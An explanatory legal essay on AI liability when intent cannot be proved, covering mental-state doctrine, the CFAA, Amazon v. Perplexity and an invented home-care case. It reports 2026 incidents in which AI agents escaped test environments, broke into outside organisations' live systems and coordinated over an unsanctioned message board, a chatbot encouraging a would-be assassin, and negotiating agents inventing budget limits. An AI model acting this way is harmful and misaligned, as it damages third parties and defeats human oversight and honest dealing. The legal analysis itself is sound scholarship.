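# Holding AI deployments accountable without proving intent

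## Intent, knowledge and fault: the terms needed

Legal accountability for AI concerns who must pay, change their conduct or face punishment when an AI system harms someone. Companies and public bodies use AI models to screen job applicants, answer customers, drive cars and decide who receives a service. When these systems make wrong decisions, the people harmed look to the law for a remedy. Many serious legal claims, including fraud, succeed only if the defendant wanted the harm, knew of it, or knew it was running a risk. Lawyers call this required state of mind the mental element, or in criminal law *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". An AI model has no mind in the legal sense, and the company that runs it can often truthfully say that nobody there knew anything was wrong.

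Other claims don't require proof of what anyone wanted or knew. A claimant may be able to show that a company broke a promise about how it makes decisions, skipped a step that a statute requires, produced unequal results for different groups, took too little care, or sold a defective product. Each claim has its own requirements, and a company that defeats one may still lose on another.

### The ladder of mental states

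The standard definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute, a US body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted in 1962. The code ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which requires none of them, ranks below negligence. Driving can illustrate all five levels, and three of the examples come from the opinions in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a US Supreme Court sentencing case.

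A person acts with purpose when the result is his "conscious object". Justice Elena Kagan's lead opinion in *Borden* gives the example of a man who hates his neighbour and drives straight at him, wanting to hit him.

Knowledge requires awareness that the result is "practically certain" to follow. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and ploughs ahead. He would prefer a clear road, but he knows the car will hit the pedestrian. Knowledge of a fact requires less certainty. Under the Code, it is enough to be aware of a high probability that the fact is true, unless the person actually believes it is false. A courier who is almost sure that a parcel contains drugs, and takes care not to open it, can therefore count as knowing.

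A reckless person "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Borden*, described someone who drives at 80 miles per hour through a neighbourhood and runs over a child. That driver saw the danger and carried on, though he did not want to hit her and was not practically certain that he would.

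Negligence differs from recklessness only in that the negligent person was unaware of the risk but should have seen it. A driver who reverses out of her driveway without looking and hits a cyclist is negligent, even though she never thought about a cyclist. Because the Code is criminal law, it requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, whereas in civil law any failure to take the care a reasonable party would have taken against a foreseeable risk is negligence. A court can decide whether there was such a failure by looking at the defendant's conduct, without asking what the defendant was thinking.

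Under strict liability, careful conduct is no defence. For example, under strict product liability, a manufacturer that sells a car with a flawed brake hose must pay if the brakes fail and the car hits a pedestrian, even if no reasonable inspection would have revealed the flaw. Criminal law uses strict liability sparingly. The Model Penal Code allows it for minor offences called violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

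Proof of a more culpable state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of purpose is enough where the law requires only recklessness. Courts also assess state of mind separately for each element of an offence. A driver may know that he is speeding but not that a child is in the road. This matters for AI because a company may know exactly how it runs a system but not know about a particular error.

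The difference between one level of fault and the next can decide a prison sentence. Charles Borden faced a 15-year minimum for illegal gun possession if three of his earlier convictions were for violent felonies, and one of the three was for reckless assault. Kagan and three other justices held that a reckless offence could not count, because the statute covered force "against the person of another" and a reckless person does not aim at anybody. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result for a different reason. The four dissenters thought a reckless offence should count because a reckless person deliberately chooses to endanger others. Civil law is even less settled. Rapp's *The Wreckage of Recklessness* calls recklessness one of the oldest and most poorly understood concepts in Anglo-American tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and says courts cannot apply its definition consistently.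 A claimant who can show that a company ran a known risk, but not that it knew of the harm, therefore has a less predictable case than the ranking of fault levels suggests.

### Intent and motive

"Intent" has a wider meaning in tort than in the *Model Penal Code*, where "intentionally" means purposely. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, a person intends a consequence if he acts with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to result (reproduced in a casebook from the legal education publisher CALI). On this definition, both of Kagan's drivers intended to hit their victims. The getaway driver's regret makes no difference, because knowledge counts "whatever his affirmative desire" (Kagan, quoted in American Law Institute 2021).

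Motive is the reason a person acted. One driver acted out of hatred and the other to escape, and Kagan treated the two alike. Motive matters only in certain claims, chiefly those for deliberate discrimination, where the claimant has to show that the defendant treated her worse because of her race, sex or another protected trait. In most disputes about AI the motive is ordinary and lawful. A company that buys a system to save money does not necessarily intend the system's mistakes. But if it knew that the mistakes were substantially certain to follow, even a good motive is no excuse.

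### What a claim needs, and who may bring it

Any civil claim for compensation needs a duty or rule that binds the defendant, a breach of it, harm caused by the breach, and a remedy that a court can order. Suppose a landlord who must keep a staircase safe leaves a step broken, and a tenant falls on it, breaks her wrist and claims her medical costs. Her claim does not depend on what the landlord knew or wanted. If she sued him for fraud instead, because he had told her that the stairs were sound, she would also have to show that he knew this was false or did not care whether it was true. This mental element is an extra requirement, and a claim without one still has to satisfy all the others.

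The usual test of cause is the "but for" test, which asks whether the loss would have happened without the breach. The remedy need not be money. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, a federal claimant may ask the court to order the defendant to stop the harmful conduct, or to declare what the claimant's rights are. Before trial, each side must hand over information, which may include copies of documents, and lawyers may question witnesses under oath. For someone harmed by an AI system, this stage may be the only chance to find out what the company had been told about the system's performance.

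Civil, criminal and regulatory cases differ in who may start them and how much they must prove:

| Kind of case | Who brings it | Usual standard of proof | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | The injured person or company | More likely than not | Compensation, or an order to act or stop |
| Criminal | The government only | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, fine, restitution |
| Regulatory | A public agency | Usually the civil standard | Penalty paid to the government, orders to comply |

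The civil standard of proof, which US lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, means anything better than even odds. A criminal conviction requires evidence so strong that "there is no reasonable doubt" (U.S. Courts, *Criminal Cases*). In a case summarised by the Federalist Society, the US Supreme Court required a standard between these two before a state may commit someone to a mental hospital against their will.

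According to the Institute for Legal Reform's *What Is the Difference Between Civil and Criminal Law?*, agency actions seek to stop harmful conduct and may lead to fines paid to the government, but they do not compensate individuals. A person who cannot afford to sue may still benefit if an agency orders the company to change its system.

A prosecutor who must prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt has a much harder task than a private claimant who only has to show that a claim with no mental element is more likely true than not. Two cases over the same AI error can end differently for that reason alone.

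### Developer, deployer, user, and two gaps

Three roles recur in AI cases. The developer builds or trains the model. The deployer is the company or public body that uses an AI system on other people. The user operates the system by typing in requests or acting on its output. One company may fill all three roles, or several may share one, as when one firm trains a general model, another adapts it to a task and a third sells it as a service. The person harmed often has none of these roles, like a job applicant who is rejected by a model and may never learn that the employer used one.

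Claims that need a mental element run into two gaps here. The first is that the model has no state of mind that the law recognises. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that the law classes AI as property, which holds no rights, owes no duties and cannot be a defendant. They compare it to an animal, since a person bitten by a dog sues the owner. The second gap concerns the company, which has no mind of its own either. The law deals with that by attribution, which means treating an employee's act or state of mind as the employer's. But when a model makes the decision alone, there may be no employee whose knowledge a court could attribute to the company.

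English law takes a similar position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published a statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that, on the taskforce's analysis, an employer is vicariously liable only for the wrongs of a legal person who is itself liable. An employer can therefore be vicariously liable for a clerk who misuses an AI tool, but not for the tool itself. The taskforce also recognises some duties that nobody can delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. A hospital would probably be liable if an AI system caused harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if it had taken care in deciding to use the system.

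A fatal crash in 2018 shows how an automated system's lack of a mind can shift blame to a person. An Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang read the decision as treating the automated system as incapable of criminal intent, although they concede that the prosecutors did not put it in those terms. Crash investigators had also found that the driver was distracted, which gave the charge against her a separate basis.

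The other gap is that the deployer can say it did not know. A manager who gives a system a broad, lawful goal has usually made no decision about the particular act that caused harm. US anti-hacking law, for instance, applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and a general instruction is poor evidence of that intent. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a chatbot's false statement can support a claim in deceit, the English claim for lying, only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. Ayres and Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) therefore warns that rules that depend on intention might shield the use of AI from liability.

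Ignorance of this kind can be honest, but it can also be convenient, because a company that never checks its system's decisions never learns of the system's errors. One legal response is constructive knowledge, which treats a party as knowing what a careful party would have known. This is not enough for claims that require actual knowledge.

The seriousness of the two gaps is disputed. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the UK statement, said at its launch that there is always "someone who has decided to deploy AI", the Law Gazette reported. On this view the model's lack of a mind hardly matters, since a court can examine the human decision to use it. That is a good answer in negligence claims, but it does not help a claimant who must prove that the human knew of the error. Lavy also acknowledged the problem of harm that follows from a reasonable, careful deployment. In that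 situation, the taskforce concludes that, outside the narrow reach of strict product liability, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means on the victim.

Courts have decided few cases that could settle the matter. When the American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, the project's reporter, law professor Mark Geistfeld, said there was not yet enough case law to restate. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage. It does not cover the loss of a job, a loan or a service, which many AI decisions cause.

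### The home-care case

In this invented case, a care agency provided help at home to 10,000 clients. It used a model bought from a vendor to set each client's hours of care. In one year the model cut the hours of 400 clients. The cuts were correct for 160 clients and wrong for the other 240, who needed the hours they lost. The agency claimed in its leaflet that a nurse reviewed every cut, but no nurse reviewed any of them. A review would have caught 210 of the 240 errors. Nobody at the agency or the vendor wanted the errors or knew of them.

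The vendor is the developer and the agency is the deployer. The office staff who enter clients' details and send out the new schedules are the users. The clients do not use the system themselves.

These facts do not establish purpose or knowledge for the errors. Recklessness would require evidence that someone at the agency saw a serious risk of wrong cuts and went ahead, and the facts contain none. But someone there may well have known that no nurse was reviewing cuts even though the leaflet promised otherwise, and for some claims that is the relevant knowledge.

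The missing review is also why nobody knew about the errors. A nurse checking the four hundred cuts a year would have seen about eight a week and overturned roughly four of them, giving the agency good reason to doubt the model within a month. Instead the agency saved the cost of the nurse and remained unaware of the errors. If a claim requires knowledge of the errors, the agency could use that ignorance as a defense.

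A nurse would have caught the errors affecting 210 of the clients, so the skipped review is clearly linked to their lost hours. The other 30 clients needed their lost hours just as much, but a review would not have prevented the loss, so they need a claim that rests on something other than the skipped review.

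## Claims that require intent or knowledge

Nobody in the home-care case wanted the wrong cuts or knew of them, so a claim over those errors that requires intent or knowledge will fail. Such a claim needs a defendant who did the prohibited act with the required state of mind. When an AI system does something nobody told it to do, no one meets both requirements, because the system that acted has no mind and the people involved did something else, such as starting a test or signing a purchase order.

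US hacking law shows the problem. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening web pages and running code. During 2026, agents broke into the computers of several outside organisations. A person who did the same would almost certainly face charges. But prosecutors had charged nobody by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

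### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal hacking statute in the United States. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue under it for their losses. Its most general offence covers obtaining information from someone else's computer. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, listed five things that a private claimant must show for this offence:

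1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorisation, or went beyond it.
3. The defendant obtained information as a result.
4. The computer was a "protected" one.
5. The losses came to at least $5,000 within one year.

For example, a dismissed salesman uses a colleague's login to copy his old employer's customer list. He meant to open the database, he knew the company had ended his access, and he obtained information. The server is "protected" because that term includes any computer used in interstate commerce, which in practice means almost any computer on the internet. If the company spends $8,000 finding out what he took, it also meets the loss requirement.

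The word "intentionally" appears only in the first element, but the Justice Department requires knowledge for the second as well. Its policy, quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant "was aware of the facts" that made the access unauthorised. The salesman would have a defence if he honestly believed his old account was still open to him.

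The Act's other main offences set different mental elements for the entry and for the harm. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to clients, discuss all but the last of these:

| Offence | State of mind for the entry or transmission | State of mind for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intent | None |
| Computer fraud | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | Covered by the intent to defraud |
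| Sending damaging code | Knowledge | Intent to cause damage |
| Reckless damage | Intent | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss | Intent | None |

Harm is easiest to prove for the last two offences, but both apply only to someone who intentionally accessed a computer without permission.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In August 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide who "accesses" a website when an AI agent does the browsing. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. If a customer asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, it takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it did not allow the company's AI products in its store. It also objected that the Assistant did not identify itself as an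 AI agent, a step that would have let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stays in force until the case is decided. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, set the order aside.

The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and in federal criminal law "whoever" means an individual or an organisation such as a company. Smith, writing for the three judges, reasoned that the Assistant could not break the law itself because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

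The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent instructions back to it, but never communicated with Amazon's servers. The judges held that this was not entry, and that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

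Amazon had argued that the Assistant's acts are Perplexity's because the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Perplexity answered that software has no intent of its own and that any intent behind a shopping trip belongs to the shopper. Earlier cases did not settle the point. The same court had held Power Ventures liable for messages it caused to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the judges had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook's computers.

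The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far, and the case has gone back to the district court. Smith left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. He noted that Amazon can still restrict its users through its terms of service.

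The judges considered an agent that relied on a user's directions and could not operate wholly independently. They did not consider an agent that reaches a computer nobody sent it to, and their reasoning only half answers that case. If an agent is a tool, its user is the natural person to hold responsible for its access. A developer that runs its own agent in a test is the user, so it cannot point to a customer. But Amazon's customer meant to visit Amazon, while a developer that starts a test in what it believes is a closed environment does not mean to visit anybody. A court could therefore treat the agent's entry as the developer's and still find that the developer did not enter intentionally. According to a headline in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), your AI agent can't violate hacking law, "But You Might." The second part is doubtful when an agent strays by itself.

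### The break-ins of 2026

In early July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. It had cut the test environment off from the internet except for one link through another company's software. On 9 July the models got past that link. Two days later they entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they took about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible.

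According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, later investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check the records of its own tests. It found that Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left some test environments connected. By September Anthropic had reported a fourth incident, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Meta attributed a break-in by one of its models to a similar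 error, and that Google made a similar disclosure. Mills also reports that OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health website.

Most of the elements of the CFAA offence look easy to prove for the Hugging Face attack. The company had given no permission, its servers were connected to the internet, and the agents sought information they needed for their task. Investigating 17,000 actions would very probably cost more than $5,000. It would be harder to prove that the defendant accessed the servers "intentionally" and, as the Justice Department requires, knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

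### Would a charge succeed?

Several former federal officials doubt it. Leonard Bailey, who headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Kiran Raj, a former senior official in the department, pointed out to Tucker that nobody had instructed the agents to enter another network. An agent "may intentionally be doing something", he said, but that intent would be hard to attribute to the company.

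Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that reports on the attack would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but a court can attribute an employee's intent to the employer, and no court has yet done the same with the apparent intent of an AI agent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Ohm also told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law in some cases.

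Other lawyers think recklessness might be enough. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime chief in the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Cohen and colleagues write that a company has arguably disregarded a known risk if it deliberately turns off safeguards, sets a highly capable model to exploit software flaws and leaves it with internet access. They advise clients to record the reasons for every such decision, because a documented risk assessment can be a good defence.

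This argument has a gap because the reckless-damage offence requires intentional entry, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Cohen and colleagues rely on two cases to get around this, but in both the defendant had chosen to reach other people's machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers. He had not directed each step, but he had built the program to spread. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the judge allowed a claim to proceed over a software update that damaged customers' cars. Porsche had not meant to cause damage, but it had meant to send the update to those cars. OpenAI, by contrast, did not choose Hugging Face or any other outside target.

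Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this. After a second, third or fourth, he said, a further break-in is at least "knowing". The excuse does weaken each time, but the companies now know only that a break-in can happen. Knowledge of a result requires practical certainty, and a company that expects its next test to stay contained does not have it. Repeated incidents are much better evidence of recklessness, since a company that has seen the danger and runs the same kind of test with the same weak barriers is consciously disregarding a risk. However, the CFAA has no offence of reckless access.

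FBI director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau will not test these theories. At a hearing in September, Patel told Senator Josh Hawley that the FBI needed to use its resources against people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and should not punish people who built something lawfully that a criminal then altered. The Hugging Face attack fits neither description, since OpenAI was not trying to commit a crime and no criminal had altered its models. Tucker reported on 24 September that the FBI had announced no investigation. In June, President Trump had ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot change the elements that prosecutors must prove.

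### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill is meant to make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. It would amend the CFAA and create criminal and civil liability.

The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarised the main provisions of a bill on AI agent liability proposed by US senators. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

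The developer provision would make the largest change. "Should have known" is constructive knowledge. Together with a failure to take reasonable precautions, it amounts to a negligence standard, whereas the statute has so far required intent or knowledge at the point of entry. OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that the models it tested in July might be able to hack, because it was testing for that ability. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

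The operator provision is harder to interpret. In 葉's summary, the agent acts recklessly, which would require courts to work out what recklessness means in software. Hawley instead described the idea to reporters as liability for users who deploy agents recklessly, which concerns only a human decision. Neither version would help prosecutors with the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids criminal laws that apply to past conduct.

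### Fraud and intentional discrimination

Fraud also requires proof of the defendant's state of mind. The claimant has to show that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant her to act on it. She also has to show that she acted on it and lost something as a result. Honest belief is a defence, even when it is careless. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the leading English case, a tramway company told investors in its prospectus that it had the right to use steam power. It needed official consent, which the authorities later refused. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed deceit, because they honestly believed the company would get consent.

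A company whose chatbot invents a refund policy has a stronger defense than those directors, because they made the false statement themselves, whereas the company's employees may not have seen the chatbot's answer before the customer did. Fraud law works well when a person uses AI to lie, for example by cloning a voice to get money from the victim's relatives. A bill against AI impersonation, listed by the law firm Steptoe (2026), accordingly keeps the traditional requirement of "intent to defraud".

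In the home-care case, a fraud claim over the wrong schedules fails because the staff who sent them believed them. A claim over the leaflet has a better chance if somebody at the agency knew the leaflet's promise of a nurse's review was false. Even then, a client would have to show that someone with that knowledge was responsible for the statement and meant clients to rely on it, and that she did rely on it, perhaps by accepting a cut she would otherwise have challenged.

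Intentional discrimination is harder still to prove, because it depends on motive. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that gave military veterans priority for government jobs. Nearly all veterans were men, so the law shut women out of many of the best posts, and the legislators must have known that it would. The Court held that a claimant under the Constitution's equal protection clause had to show that the state acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

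Under that test, even knowledge of a biased result does not prove intentional discrimination. If the home-care model's errors had fallen mainly on one ethnic group and a manager had noticed and done nothing, a claimant would still have to prove that the manager wanted that group to lose hours. The claim succeeds when a person writes the discrimination into the system. In 2022, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that it had programmed its hiring software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled the following year. Most models can produce unequal results without such a rule, which is why some statutes let claimants rely on the results alone.

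### The case for keeping mental elements

The law could drop the mental element whenever an AI system is involved. California has moved some way in this direction with a statute that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. But there are good reasons to be wary of doing this in criminal law.

Moral blame is one claim that requires intent or knowledge. A conviction condemns the defendant as well as punishing him, and most people think that only someone who chose to do wrong deserves to be condemned. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer took old bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them, believing that the Air Force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction for taking government property because the jury had not been required to decide whether he meant to steal.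 Murphy has said that executives could face prison if their AI products do damage. If prosecutors didn't need proof of intent or knowledge, that could include an executive who ran a careful test that went wrong. It could also deter useful work, since developers test for hacking ability partly to find out what their models could do in the wrong hands. The Justice Department has already stopped prosecuting outside researchers who probe systems for flaws in good faith, under policies that Bailey helped to write.

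People also need fair warning of what the law forbids. Smith was concerned that if Perplexity had broken the law by helping people shop, its customers might be criminals too, for aiding or conspiring with it. Someone who asks an assistant to find a kettle has no reason to expect criminal liability. The intent requirement protects ordinary users of AI agents as much as the companies that make them, and a rule written with OpenAI in mind could also apply to a shopkeeper whose ordering agent accesses a supplier's private files.

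Under a related principle, the rule of lenity, courts read a criminal statute in the defendant's favour when its meaning is truly ambiguous. Smith relied on it as a further reason to reject Amazon's reading of "access". The rule leaves Congress to decide whether the Act should cover autonomous agents, and the Hawley–Murphy bill puts that question before it. Bailey doubts that an amendment aimed at AI would help much, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

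These arguments are much weaker when the claimant only wants compensation, because an order to pay for damage carries little of the condemnation that makes a mental element necessary before a prison sentence. Yet victims can sue under the CFAA only over a violation of its criminal provisions, so Hugging Face would have to prove the same intent as a prosecutor, although only to the civil standard of proof. Courts also interpret the Act the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a company sued for repair costs benefits from a rule designed to protect people from prison. Ohm suggested to the senators that victims and regulators could instead use existing state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices.

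## Supplying the missing state of mind

A claimant who must prove intent or knowledge may be able to show that the company's employees or the programmer had it. Some scholars would infer it from the AI system's behaviour, and others would have the law presume it. The usefulness of each approach depends on whether it establishes knowledge of the harmful act itself or only provides evidence that somebody was careless.

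### Employer liability

An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits while doing her job, a rule US lawyers call *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). In *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's criminal conviction because its assistant traffic manager had agreed to illegal rebates for sugar shippers. The Court treated both the manager's act and his state of mind as the railway's.

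Attribution therefore moves a state of mind from one legal person to another but cannot create one. If an AI agent had agreed to the rebates, the court would have had an act to attribute but no intent to go with it. Mukherjee and Chang also point out that legal agency requires both sides to consent to the relationship, and software cannot consent.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think employer liability fits AI better than this suggests. On their account, a company's standing instructions to an agent work like a job description, so broader instructions bring more of the agent's conduct within the job. A company that delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. This is a good answer to whose act it was, since a company that tells an agent to get the best price cannot easily disown the deal. But a claimant in fraud also has to show that somebody knew the agent's statement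 was false, and broad instructions are not evidence of that.

Criminal law has a related rule for people who act through others. Someone who sends an unwitting courier to deliver poisoned cakes is guilty of murder, while the courier, an "innocent agent", is not. This rule covers a person who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime, but not cases where the person giving the instructions is innocent too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes agents that hire people through online job platforms. Suppose a user asks an agent to recover a car he has lent out, and the agent sends a hired driver to the wrong address, where the driver takes someone else's car. Nobody has stolen the car, because the driver believes it is the user's, the user knows nothing about the address, and the agent has no mind.

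Krook discusses the real case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him on royal property in 2021. Chail had told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it had replied "I'm impressed". Krook argues that a human who gave Chail that encouragement would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and no court has found that a chatbot can have that intent.

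### Pooled knowledge and deliberate ignorance

Sometimes no single employee knows enough, but several do between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that sum. The bank had not reported these withdrawals, although the law required it to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. The appeals court approved an instruction telling the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew collectively. The judges observed that companies "compartmentalize knowledge" and should not benefit from doing so.

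Other courts have limited the idea. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could not add together what separate employees innocently knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The judges feared that pooling employees' knowledge would reduce the knowledge requirement to something close to negligence.

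In the home-care case, pooling employees' knowledge can't help with the 240 wrong cuts, because no employee knew of any of them. It might help with the leaflet. The marketing manager may know only that the leaflet promises a nurse's review, and the head of scheduling only that no nurse reviews anything. If a court pooled their knowledge, the agency would count as knowing that its leaflet was false. A client suing for fraud would still have to find somebody who meant her to rely on the falsehood, and courts are even less willing to piece together an intention from several innocent people than to pool what they know.

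Under the doctrine of deliberate ignorance, or wilful blindness, a court can treat a defendant who avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. The leading US case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents without telling him that it was a copy. The Supreme Court treated the company as knowing of the rival's patent. It held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

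Gervais and Nay would apply this doctrine to companies that decline to test an opaque system when tests are available. Their argument is strongest where somebody had a specific warning. Without one, both requirements are hard to meet. Most companies know that AI models make mistakes, but that is much weaker than believing that this model is probably making this mistake. Companies also skip tests for many reasons, including cost, so skipping one is not usually a deliberate step to avoid knowledge.

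Nothing in the home-care case suggests that the agency skipped the nurse's review for fear of what it would find. But if a manager had written in an email that the agency should not check a sample of the cuts because it would then have to restore the hours, a court could treat the agency as knowing of the errors. A claimant who relies on deliberate ignorance therefore needs internal messages, complaints and records of cancelled audits, which she can normally get only once a lawsuit is under way.

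### The programmer

Contract law has been applied more to unsupervised software because it rarely depends on what anyone was thinking. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew of or reviewed their actions. State of mind matters when one side claims that it made a mistake and the other side knew.

The Singapore Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v. B2C2* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a computer program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine stopped normal offers from reaching the market. B2C2's program was set to respond to a lack of market information by offering to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for ten bitcoin per unit, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's system accepted these offers while automatically closing the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money.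 B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had never meant to pay such a price and B2C2 must have known it. But programs had made the trades, and no one at B2C2 knew of them at the time. The majority instead asked whether Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written its program, had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback offer, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. They found that he had not, and Quoine lost on the contracts.

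In dissent, Jonathan Mance asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach amounts to a test of constructive knowledge, which would have helped Quoine because it does not depend on what anyone foresaw while writing the code.

The majority's reasoning depended on the program being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had typed in the fallback price himself, so it made sense to ask him why. Engineers do not type in the decisions of a model that has learned from data. The home-care vendor's staff chose the training records and the settings, but no one there chose the cut a particular client received. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop when courts had to deal with AI that might be said to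 have a mind of its own.

Looking to the programmer's state of mind therefore works best for a rule that somebody wrote down, where the evidence is the code, the design notes and the author's explanation. In the Hugging Face case, the nearest equivalent would be the staff who set up the test, and the question would be what they expected their agents to do.

### The model's own behaviour

Courts never see a human defendant's intent directly either. They infer it from conduct, and Gervais and Nay argue that they could do the same with an AI agent. They propose five factors:

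1. **Autonomy:** whether the system chooses its own methods under a broad instruction.
2. **Persistence:** whether it keeps to its goal when it meets obstacles.
3. **Reliance:** whether its design leads people to trust it.
4. **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain its behaviour afterwards.
5. **Context:** whether the company uses it in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people.

They support the second factor with an experiment. In fifty trials, an AI agent had to build a web server with a login system while the test environment produced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. In another experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times and always reached agreement. Some invented budget limits that were not in their instructions.

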